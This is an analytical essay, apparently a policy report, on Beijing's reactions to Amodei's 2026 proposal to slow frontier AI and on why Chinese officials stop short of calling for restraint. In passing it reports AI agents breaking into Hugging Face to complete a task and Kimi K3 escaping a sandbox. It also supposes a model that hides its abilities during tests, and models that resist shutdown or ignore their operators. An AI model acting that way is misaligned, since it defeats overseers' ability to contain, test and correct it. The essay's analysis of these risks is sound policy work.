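Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China might continue at full speed. He proposed holding China back while American companies slowed down. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he wanted Washington to keep both advanced AI chips and the machines for making them out of China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. He also called for better protection against the theft of model weights and for measures against "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model.

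Amodei believed these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", and Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted that line. But he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". A Radio France Internationale report (2026) compared the talks he had in mind to the strategic arms limitation negotiations of the Cold War.

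The two halves of Amodei's essay depend on each other. A country that slows down alone gives up its lead, so he needed a way to slow China too. If China were short of chips, American companies could spend longer on safety without losing first place. From Beijing's perspective, China would have to accept slower AI development to make American caution possible, before anyone has offered it anything in return.

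### The answers from Beijing

The *Global Times*, a state tabloid, replied the next day with a Chinese commentary, *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026), which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" disguised as an appeal to end ruinous competition. It objected most to the order of Amodei's plan, which was to choke off China's supplies first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. The newspaper saw the same aim in Pax Silica, the American-led AI coalition, which excludes China.

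The Global Times commentary acknowledged that rapid progress in AI had "indeed" brought safety risks and a danger of loss of control, and it called these problems for all of humanity. It argued against Amodei that excluding China would make trial and error more expensive and a loss of control much more likely, according to the translation that Reuters gave in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The commentary did not explain how. One plausible reason is that developers who cannot share information about failures will repeat each other's. But an unrestricted race could also raise the risk, and the commentary did not compare the two.

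On Monday, 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo was replying to a question about an essay that warned about both AI and China, and he did not specify which warning he considered fearmongering. In a later version, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), the Associated Press took him to mean the warnings about China. That reading fits the rest of his sentence, which is about relations between countries.

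The commerce ministry complained about American "technological hegemony" days before Amodei's essay came out, according to the Global Times, though Stan reported the complaint as a reply to him. The ministry was responding to the FBI and two other American agencies, which had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models. It called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly of the industry. The ministry was defending Chinese companies in a trade dispute, so its response is no evidence of its view of a slowdown.

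### A suspicion older than the essay

Beijing had made most of these points before Amodei wrote about pacing. Its underlying complaint was over-securitization, the stretching of "national security" to justify export controls and exclusion.

China Central Television's *美国筑起AI墙* (2026), an August commentary from the state broadcaster, describes how this supposedly works. In its account, American officials first attach a damaging label to a Chinese industry, then blacklist its companies, then add reviews and finally sanctions. The commentators said this had happened to electric cars and solar panels and was now happening to AI and robots. Since June, they wrote, Washington had blacklisted nearly ten Chinese AI companies along with several universities and research institutes, and had acted against Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters. The reason given each time was either a security risk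 or the theft of intellectual property. They compared "national security" to a basket into which America drops anyone who might become its equal.

Their best example is Unitree, a Chinese robot maker. In June, a week after Nvidia announced a humanoid robot design with Unitree, the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of companies with military ties. According to the commentary, one of the grounds was that China's industry ministry had recognized the firm as a promising specialist manufacturer. If an ordinary industrial award counts as evidence of a military link, most successful Chinese companies could be listed. The commentators did not discuss the other grounds, which may have been stronger.

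China's own rules for chatbots treat political dissent as a safety problem. This makes its complaint that other countries treat too many issues as security matters less persuasive, though the complaint could still be correct.

Anthropic was a target of Chinese criticism well before September. In a May paper on American leadership in AI, the company argued that authoritarian rulers had always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It therefore ranked a lead for the Chinese Communist Party among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under China's science ministry, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it advised Washington to slow China down when the two countries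 could have been talking.

Relations worsened over the summer. In late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of holding more than 28 million conversations with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts, according to *异教徒Anthropic，与全世界结仇*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Alibaba classed Anthropic's programming tool as high-risk software and had its staff uninstall it. In July the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful Chinese models in the United States, Semafor reported.

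The two governments were meanwhile preparing to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, took this as a signal of Beijing's biggest concern and connected it with Xi's July speech, in which he said AI should stay under human control but also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". The account is not an official organ, so its warning shows the worries of people near the state media and does not commit the government to anything. The warning came before Amodei's essay, which then seemed to confirm it.

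### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The charge of containment combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the risk is exaggerated, that the people who warn of it have something to gain, and that their remedy treats China unfairly. Chinese texts differ considerably in which of these claims they make.

| Who | Is the risk exaggerated? | Is the messenger self-interested? | Is the remedy unfair? |
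|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, July speech | No; AI must stay under human control | Not discussed | Opposes overstretching national security |
| Commerce ministry, before the essay | Not discussed | Yes; the US wants a monopoly | Rejects the distillation accusations |
| Yuyuan Tantian, before the essay | Not discussed | Suspects a motive of containment | Fears that safety talks could restrict China |
| Global Times commentary, 13 September | No; loss of control is a shared problem | Yes; Washington wants to keep its dominance | Yes |
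| Foreign ministry, 14 September | Unclear; "fearmongering" could mean either warning | Not discussed | Objects to confrontation |
| Hu Xijin, 14 September | No | Partly; safety is also a motive | Yes |

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times* with a huge online following, most clearly separated the claim that AI is dangerous from the claim that slowing it is meant to contain China. He wrote in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (胡, 2026) that he believed Amodei wanted to remove a real danger. He thought Amodei also openly wanted to turn the slowdown into a "cage" for Chinese AI. The day before, in *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026), Hu had written that AI was showing signs of betraying humanity. He blamed this on the American approach, which he compared to training an ever larger brain without a body. He argued that China, by contrast, gives its AI useful work in factories, banks and power grids.

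The comparison flatters China, and it doesn't explain why a model with a task would be safer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a task, and they broke in to try to complete it. Chinese developers are also building agents and training larger models. Hu's account still shows how a nationalist writer can fully accept the danger and see no reason for China to slow down, by treating it as an American problem.

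The claim that AI's dangers are exaggerated comes mainly from people without official posts. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. A company that builds something civilization depends on becomes "strategic infrastructure", he said, which raises its value and keeps competitors out. But he also said people should take the long-term risks seriously. The newspaper also quoted Western skeptics, including the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

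The three claims call for different responses. If the risk is exaggerated, nobody needs to slow down. If the messenger is self-interested, other people should check the evidence. If the remedy is unfair, governments should look for a fairer one, such as limits that bind American and Chinese companies equally. The *Global Times* commentary argues that because the remedy is unfair, "controlling the pace" has lost its meaning. The conclusion doesn't follow, and the paper did not suggest fairer terms.

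### Why the charge is persuasive

Amodei openly stated the motive that the charge alleges, so critics do not have to infer it. They often say that a pause would freeze an American lead, but he hoped for more than that.

Even an equal slowdown would favor whoever is ahead. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones, the upper end of the estimate Hu cites. If every developer worked at half speed, Chinese companies would need a year to reach today's American level. If export controls cut China's speed to a quarter of today's, those companies would need two years. American developers would keep advancing in the meantime, and they would have longer to sell the best product.

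Timing adds to the suspicion, because Washington began restricting advanced chips in 2022, when hardly anyone in government was worried about AI escaping control. Those controls are already in place, but no slowdown has begun. In the same week, President Donald Trump rejected calls for his administration to slow AI down and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese officials could therefore see the United States as carrying out one half of Amodei's plan and refusing the other.

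The companies that give the warnings keep building. Critics in the United States also noticed that Anthropic was asking for a slower race while it was ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and concluded that the industry should not regulate itself. The same suspicion that leads the *Global Times* to reject a slowdown led Karpf to want stronger public control of AI companies.

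Anthropic has since gone beyond warnings and made a small sacrifice. In late November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A reader in Beijing would be right to think that the announcement had changed little in the race.

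Anthropic's financial interests can support either view of its motives. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing for the share sale, warned investors that stricter rules in the West could help competitors in less regulated places. A slowdown limited to democratic countries could therefore cost Anthropic money, which counts against the idea that calling for one is only a sales pitch. But the same fear gives the company a commercial reason to want its Chinese competitors held back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point when she told the Global Times that cheap Chinese open-source models threaten Anthropic's business.

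### The DeepSeek researcher's post

Distrust of Anthropic has spread to Chinese engineers, who might otherwise be its natural partners on safety. On 13 September, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published a personal blog post that went viral. Zhang's ChinaTalk article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates large parts of it.

Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips, and expected AI to write them as well as he does within six months or a year. He imagined two possible futures, one where AI makes everyone much richer and another where a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority, as in the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. He feared that Anthropic would bring about the second, and compared its control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He had stayed at DeepSeek because it gives its models away.

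Zhang rightly calls the comparison grotesque, but it drew overwhelmingly supportive comments and sympathetic coverage in the Chinese media, including state-owned Yicai. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. Some commenters called Amodei's talk of major risks alarmist.

Liu himself expected AI to surpass him, and mourned the loss of a skill he had spent years perfecting. He kept working because, if he stopped, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. Amodei gives a similar reason for building AI, that holding back would leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Because each man fears what happens if the other's side wins, each has a reason to hurry when the other warns about AI.

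Zhang thinks many Chinese analysts misread Amodei because they search company accounts and opinion polls for his real motives and miss how sincere he is. At a conference in Seoul that summer, she had explained to a well-traveled Chinese AI professional Amodei's view that democracies should lead in a technology this powerful and so should keep chips from China. The professional was baffled that there was nothing more to it. But Amodei's sincerity is not very reassuring to China, because a company that believes a Chinese lead would endanger the world has less room to compromise than one that only wants market share and might settle for a commercial deal.

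### What the charge cannot settle

None of this shows that the danger is unreal. The incident at Hugging Face happened, whatever Amodei's motives are. He also admitted that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic, which a company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to disclose.

Chinese institutions had also reached much the same view on their own. On 14 September, the day Guo complained of fearmongering, TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, which warns about self-accelerating AI and models that escape from tests. These are Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. His essay was only two days old, so the drafters could hardly have copied them from it, though he and they may have drawn on the same industry reports.

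The suspicion is mutual. Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, so people in each capital were hearing that slowing down would help the other country. American technology companies have long used the fear of losing to China to resist any rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the habit back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a privacy scandal at Facebook. If containing China were the only aim, a slowdown would be a strange choice, because Washington could keep the chip controls without slowing its own companies, which is roughly what Trump prefers.

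Amodei's offer of cooperation is real but hard for Beijing to accept. He told CBS that he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). A freelance policy adviser wrote in The Straits Times that China is unlikely to join talks after being called a "grave danger" (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, 2026). Security scholars would call this a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself look to another like preparations for attack, and the second country arms in response. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers believe, competition between great powers is reckless and only cooperation makes sense.

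Amodei could answer that cooperation depends on both countries, and that a lead gives America something to bargain with. That may be true, but a lead can also remove the incentive to bargain. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, speaking to the Associated Press, questioned how Washington could seek China's help on frontier safety while cutting off its computing power: "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

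Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes the most defensible position, that Anthropic's warning deserves serious attention but shouldn't become cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Thorbecke would do this by keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither side trades chips or tariffs for promises about catastrophic risk. That separation works well enough for sharing information about accidents. It would be much harder to maintain for a limit on frontier models, because inspectors can count computing power most easily, and export controls already restrict it.

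## Why the warnings stop short of calling for restraint

Despite the official warnings, none of the main Chinese texts calls for developers to pause or sets a level of ability at which training should stop. Officials have not explained the omission, so outsiders have to infer the reason from what officials write, whom they address and what they do.

There are five plausible explanations. Officials may fear that talk of catastrophe would damage AI's reputation, or suspect that calls for restraint are meant to contain China. They may care more about threats to Party rule than about faulty models. They may see AI as a useful industry rather than a path to superintelligence. Or they may expect American companies to encounter the dangers first and solve them. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations.

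| Explanation | What officials would do if it were the main reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of stigma | Avoid alarming language, especially toward the public and foreign customers | Official warnings of extinction that reach those audiences |
| Suspicion of containment | Reject American proposals but consider similar limits on equal terms | Rejection of limits whoever proposes them |
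| Priority of political control | Put threats to the Party first and give agencies the job of fighting them | Detailed official work on models that escape control |
| AI as a useful industry | Plan for AI sector by sector and take little interest in superintelligence | Serious Chinese efforts to build self-improving AI |
| A follower's confidence | Study American failures and put off limits while China is behind | Strict limits before China catches up |

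### Fear of giving AI a bad name

Beijing has a lot to lose if people come to see AI as illegitimate. AI Plus depends on demand from factories, hospitals and households, and China's diplomacy in the Global South depends on governments trusting models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. Officials might therefore avoid saying in public that AI could cause a catastrophe, even if they privately accept that it could.

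The difference between audiences supports this explanation. China's plans for developing countries hardly mention loss of control, while its domestic technical framework describes models that resist shutdown. There is also some concern about scaring people away from ordinary products. The legal scholar Zou Xuegeng (邹学庚, 2026) wrote in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, a newspaper article that *Qiushi*'s website reprinted, that Chinese law does not treat AI simply as a source of risk to contain. Zou warned that a policy concerned only with safety would hold back customer-service bots and office assistants. But this concern about ordinary products doesn't explain why the warnings don't mention limits on frontier AI.

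Chinese has two words for this complaint, 污名化 (to stigmatize) and 妖魔化 (to demonize), but officials do not appear to have applied either to AI as a technology. The explanation is therefore an inference by outside observers.

In Xinhua's Chinese report of the foreign ministry's September reply to Amodei, the spokesman objected to people who spread "threat narratives" (威胁叙事). Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), translates this as "fear-mongering" and leaves out the reporter's question about China, so an English reader could easily think the ministry was dismissing the dangers of AI itself.

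In *“中国AI威胁论”*, a commentary on the state website China.com.cn, Xie Hui (谢卉, 2026), a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, objected to treating normal technological development as a security matter without limit. Xie wrote that people who put labels on technology often have intentions, though the technology itself has none. The main example was a Reuters report that linked Chinese humanoid robot contests and university research to preparations for war, although Reuters had found no armed humanoids in service. Xie pointed out that the American army was exploring similar robots. Xie still accepted that military AI brings serious risks and wanted all countries to discuss human control and misjudgment. Xie's complaint is about the stigma placed on *Chinese* AI, and the proposed remedy is to judge every country by the same standard.

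Other state media make the same complaint. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accuses American companies and politicians of trying to "smear China's AI industry". The same outlet's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) attacks an American lobbying group, Build American AI, for stirring up fear of China. The group was also promoting AI, and its backers included a co-founder of OpenAI.

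Chinese media have been willing to print alarming claims about AI in general. On 10 September the state news site Guangming Online ran a *Global Times* story under a headline about a "doomsday warning" (translated in David Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). The story reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Censors who wanted to protect AI's reputation at home could have kept it off a state site. They may have been less worried because it was about an American company.

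Some Chinese scholars criticize doomsday talk. In *AI 时代的数智治理*, Chen Yun (陈云, 2025) called for moving past both technological utopias and doomsday stories. Chen also warned of job losses and "technofeudalism" in the same article, so the criticism was not an attempt to make AI look harmless.

The Chinese public seems to like AI, which makes a domestic stigma against it less likely but also gives officials some goodwill to protect. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of nearly 24,000 people in 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. The question was also about products and services, and someone who enjoys a translation app may still want limits on superintelligence. To measure support for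 restraint, a pollster would have to ask whether the government should delay a powerful model until it passes a safety test, even if China fell further behind.

In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, Lily Kuo writes that many people in China see doomsday warnings as remote and distinctly Western. Jobs are a more immediate concern. Samm Sacks (2026), a China specialist at the think tank New America, writes in a *Financial Times* column that taxi drivers' protests caught the leadership's attention when Baidu put driverless taxis on the streets of Wuhan. If AI becomes unpopular in China, unemployment is a more likely cause than a warning in a Party journal.

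### Suspicion of containment

Suspicion of American motives explains the tone of Beijing's answer to Amodei well. According to Xie, the suspicion reinforces itself because warnings about Chinese AI become reasons to restrict it, and the restrictions then make the warnings look more necessary.

Two reports in the *Global Times* support this explanation but also show a problem with it. In Chen Qingrui (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chinese experts argued that no "winner" of an AI race could escape the technology's risks. Accepting the danger while rejecting the rivalry is what one would expect if their real objection were to containment. Two days later, in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts also saw containment in the opposite American position. US House Speaker Mike Johnson had said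 that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and the experts thought that he and Amodei shared an aim.

They may be right about the aim, since both men want America to stay ahead. But if slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as containment, then any American proposal about the pace of AI would count as containment. The suspicion also cannot explain why a slowdown in particular is unacceptable.

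Limits that no American has asked for provide a better test. Beijing could forbid its own companies to train a model beyond some level of ability until the model passed an inspection. It could do this without mentioning Washington, and distrust of Amodei is no reason to rule it out. Xi did not ask for restraint when he addressed the Politburo on AI in 2018 either, before Washington had imposed its main chip controls and when the heads of American laboratories were not campaigning for a slowdown. China's preference for development therefore predates its dispute with Washington and the American laboratories.

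Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo at that 2018 session, gave a more general reason on 2 December 2026, when he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays his remarks from a report in the *South China Morning Post*. Gao, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, wanted regulators to make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding the technology back. He was answering American calls for a slowdown, but his argument would apply just as well to a Chinese proposal.

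### Chen Yixin's six dangers

If the Party cares mainly about its own power, one would expect its security officials to worry most about political enemies who use AI. The best evidence for this comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's civilian intelligence service. On 13 September 2026 Chen (陈一新, 2026) published *全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展* ("Build a comprehensive AI security barrier and promote AI's healthy, orderly development") in the CAC's magazine. The Chinese financial site JRJ.com reprinted his list of six risks, in this order:

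| Chen's category | His main examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumors and stir up hostility |
| 2. Cyberattack and defense | American models, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, that speed up the search for software flaws |
| 3. Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies that mine data; Chinese users who give sensitive information to foreign AI products |
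| 4. Unequal technological development | Foreign blacklists, technology controls and closed systems |
| 5. Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility and outdated laws |
| 6. Warfare | AI for intelligence, decisions and targeting in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

Loss of control is not one of the six categories. Chen mentioned open-source agents, including the popular tool "Lobster" (龙虾), but he worried that outsiders could take over a user's device, not that the agent might act on its own. Foreign technology controls come before algorithms that nobody can inspect. In every category except social governance, the main threat comes from foreign governments, hostile groups or careless users.

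To show the scale of the political danger, Chen noted that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. He feared that hostile forces could now produce political rumors cheaply and in bulk, and he called this a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.

His remedies match that diagnosis. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring and early warning, and more research on chips and software. Chen also wanted faster progress on laws covering AI research and development as well as use. Such laws could include limits on frontier models, but he did not ask for any. Near the start of the essay, he called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" (David Cowhig's translation).

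A spy chief can be expected to put spies and subversion near the top of any list, so the order shows one ministry's priorities more reliably than those of the whole leadership, though that ministry is powerful. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argued in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart.

### Control against speed

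In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, extends Chen's essay into a wider argument. Lee writes that Americans debate *safety* against speed, or how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them. The main Chinese debate, in Lee's account, is about *control* against speed, or how quickly AI can spread through society before it weakens the Party's command of information, data and social order. "Speed" also has a different meaning in China, because industrial policy there gives as much weight to adoption as to better models.

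Lee associates the state security ministry and the CAC with control, and the NDRC and the industry ministry, which carry out AI Plus, with speed. Local officials add to the pressure for speed because they want to show that their areas are adopting AI. The division is rough. For instance, the industry ministry helped issue rules for labeling AI content, and the CAC supervises the committee behind the national safety framework.

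On this account, a frontier model can satisfy both the planners and the censors and still be dangerous. Suppose a company trains a useful model that writes excellent software, refuses to discuss forbidden political subjects and stores its data in China. If the model has also learned to hide its abilities during tests, neither group has much reason to look for that, and their usual checks would not find it.

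Lee acknowledged that some people in China study frontier risk, including officials at the science ministry and researchers in Shanghai, but they appear to have much less power. Companies worry more about breaking content rules than about crossing some future threshold of AI ability, because a political mistake could damage their business now. Lee also found little sign in public doctrine that the military wants restraint. Chinese strategists have written about "intelligentized" warfare for more than a decade.

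Sacks accepts that Party control is central to Chinese regulation, but she disagrees with the stronger claim that China cares only about protecting the Party. She often hears Western commentators say that American researchers want to protect humanity while Beijing wants to protect itself, and she notes that this claim serves as an excuse to block new safeguards in the United States. She points to a CAC-linked September report on advanced AI that covers attacks on power and transport systems as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. She wrote that a reader could at first mistake it for an American or European safety memo.

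Lee puts the CAC firmly on the side of control, so its connection to that report is a problem for the simple version of the argument. The leadership's view of AI had also broadened well before 2026. In a 2024 interview published by China Media Project, a specialist said that Chinese leaders had stopped seeing AI governance mainly as managing public opinion and begun to see it as a matter of national power.

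Lee asks "whose control" Xi means when he says that AI must stay under human control. Even if he means the Party's, an AI system that ignores its operators is still a threat. A party that wants to control everything should be especially afraid of such a system, and its desire for control could lead to stricter limits on frontier models than any Western government has tried.

China's warnings may stop short of calling for restraint because officials are confident that the state could contain a rogue AI. Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. Few governments could do this faster. But it would work only if the system was running on computers in China, officials noticed it in time, and the country could bear the shutdown. An internet blackout becomes more disruptive each year as AI Plus puts AI into more factories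 and hospitals. It also wouldn't stop copies of a Chinese open-weight model on servers in other countries.

### One useful industry, or a road to superintelligence

People who expect AI to become a better kind of factory software have no reason to stop building it. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan says Xi sees AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries. He says people in the United States have long understood AI in terms of AGI, so each accident or mathematical breakthrough makes them ask whether AGI is close. China's political leaders look at the same events without AGI in mind.

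Sheehan called AI "far and away" the technology that Chinese leaders care about most. His argument was about what they want from it, and AI Plus, with its lists of industries and public services, fits his description. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, offered what he called a hot take about the American side of the comparison. He thinks Western developers took their picture of the future from the science fiction they read when they were young.

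The two countries' researchers also tend to imagine AGI differently. Zilan Qian found that Chinese scientists often expect human-level intelligence to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine it arriving suddenly, as software improves software. Qian connects these views to each country's resources, since China is short of advanced chips but strong in robotics, and the United States has plenty of chips but weaker manufacturing.

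Restraint seems less urgent if AGI arrives slowly through robotics, because regulators could watch it develop and tighten the rules as they learned, which a sudden leap would not allow. Progress would be slow because a robot can practice picking up a cup only so many times a day, and each new generation of machines has to be manufactured.

But Chinese companies are also working on the fast route. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

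Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he admits he is an outlier. He notes that Moonshot names AGI as a goal alongside global expansion, and that other companies discuss self-improvement in calls with investors. Executives have good reason to sound ambitious to investors, so these statements are stronger evidence of what the companies want than of what they can do.

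The LessWrong post says that many Chinese developers probably expect AGI but not superintelligence. An engineer with this view might see a self-training model as a way to save on staff. The same project looks much more dangerous to someone who expects the model to keep improving past the human level.

So this explanation fits the planners better than the laboratories, and it is becoming less convincing even for the planners. The 2026 safety framework describes AI progress as already self-accelerating, so leaders who read it can no longer assume that everyone around them sees AI as an ordinary industry.

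Sheehan added a reason why even someone who believes in very powerful AI might feel less urgency. Some American officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, think that whichever of the two countries reaches superintelligence first could permanently dominate the other. Sheehan said that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. If Chinese leaders share the specialists' doubts, they have less reason to risk everything to build superintelligence first, but also less reason to negotiate a halt before anyone builds it. There is no good public evidence of whether they do.

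### Waiting for the leaders to solve it

According to Chorzempa, Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can "piggyback" on American companies' work on the hard problems of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and security. A laboratory that believes this would keep building while it watched what went wrong elsewhere.

Chinese behavior often fits a strategy of copying safety measures after others have tested them. Zhong Yan's July commentary drew its lessons from OpenAI's accident, and Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to face such risks. Chen's examples of dangerous hacking models were both American. Copying is a reasonable strategy in many industries. A carmaker that adopts seat belts after a competitor has tested them saves money, and its customers are just as safe.

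Frontier AI is a harder case because the follower is close behind. Suppose an American company builds a model with a dangerous ability in January and needs a year to learn how to control it. A Chinese company six months behind reaches the same ability in July. Even if the American company publishes its solution at once, the Chinese company will have had a dangerous model for six months without knowing how to control it. A smaller gap between the companies would make that period longer.

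Safety methods developed by American companies may not transfer to China either. The companies have commercial reasons to keep some methods secret. Other methods work only while the model stays on the company's own servers, so they can't be used for open-weight models. Chinese companies therefore need some safety methods that their American competitors have little reason to invent.

Events are also weakening China's confidence as a follower in AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox in August, so Chinese models have begun to cause incidents too. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a column published on 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) wrote that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

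China's September response to Amodei's plan fits this explanation poorly. A follower that relies on the leader to solve the dangers should welcome a slowdown by the leader to work on them, since the follower gets safer methods and a chance to catch up. Chinese officials could have praised that half of the plan while rejecting the chip controls. They attacked the whole plan, which suggests that suspicion mattered more in that case than a follower's self-interest.

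### The danger and the remedy

The hardest test for all five explanations is an article that *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published on 16 November. In it, Qing Yuan warned that AI might threaten human survival, two months after the foreign ministry had complained of fearmongering. This suggests that officials had no firm rule against frightening people about AI, because a Party journal would be the least likely to break one.

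The essay had precedents. The *People's Daily* had discussed superintelligence in January, and the national safety framework had mentioned risks to human survival in September. Weng Chunlu (翁春露, 2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, even wrote of an AI "Chernobyl accident" in the paper *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. Fear of stigmatizing AI in general is therefore not convincing as the main explanation. A narrower version is still plausible for diplomacy, where Chinese officials still say little about catastrophe to the governments they hope will adopt Chinese models.

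Who gives the warning matters. When Amodei warned of catastrophe, he also asked Washington to keep chips from China. Qing Yuan warned of something similar but asked other countries to stop citing security to justify such controls. The essay also appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, when Beijing had reason to look serious about shared risks. Suspicion of containment explains why Amodei's warning met with anger and Qing Yuan's could appear in *Qiushi*, but not why Qing Yuan, writing for a Chinese audience in a Party journal, also stopped short of proposing a pause.

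In 2021, Gao Wen and his co-authors warned that self-improving AI would end in catastrophe without sufficient countermeasures, but in December 2026 he opposed restrictions that would hinder AI. He does not accept that the risk justifies slowing down. His call for trustworthy systems suggests that he sees better engineering as the countermeasure, which would make the two positions compatible.

The limit, then, applies to remedies, though people can still discuss stricter ones. A journal article by Weng, a student, proposes safety thresholds and designs that assume the worst case, and Qing Yuan can call for undefined red lines. But no senior official has tied either thresholds or red lines to the training of a frontier model.

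Two of the explanations account for that gap better than the rest. China's confidence as a follower makes limits seem premature, though that confidence should weaken as Chinese models improve. Limits also lack a strong sponsor in the contest between control and speed, because the planners are responsible for adoption and the security agencies mainly for political order. Both explanations reflect an older conviction that falling behind is itself a danger, which Gao expressed more directly than any of the official warnings did. An official who proposed stopping a promising Chinese model would have to argue against that conviction.

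## Whether the warnings have changed Chinese rules and company practice

A Chinese company must file an AI model with the CAC before offering it to the public, and must label the model's output. But none of the main AI rules requires the company to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Official guidance describes both dangers, and some Chinese developers and laboratories have begun testing for them voluntarily.

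### From training to release

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a frontier model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot and later publish the weights.

The company has few legal duties during training. China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures that the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023, covers services for the public in mainland China. It exempts organizations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. The company therefore doesn't have to tell the CAC that training has begun, however much computing power it uses.

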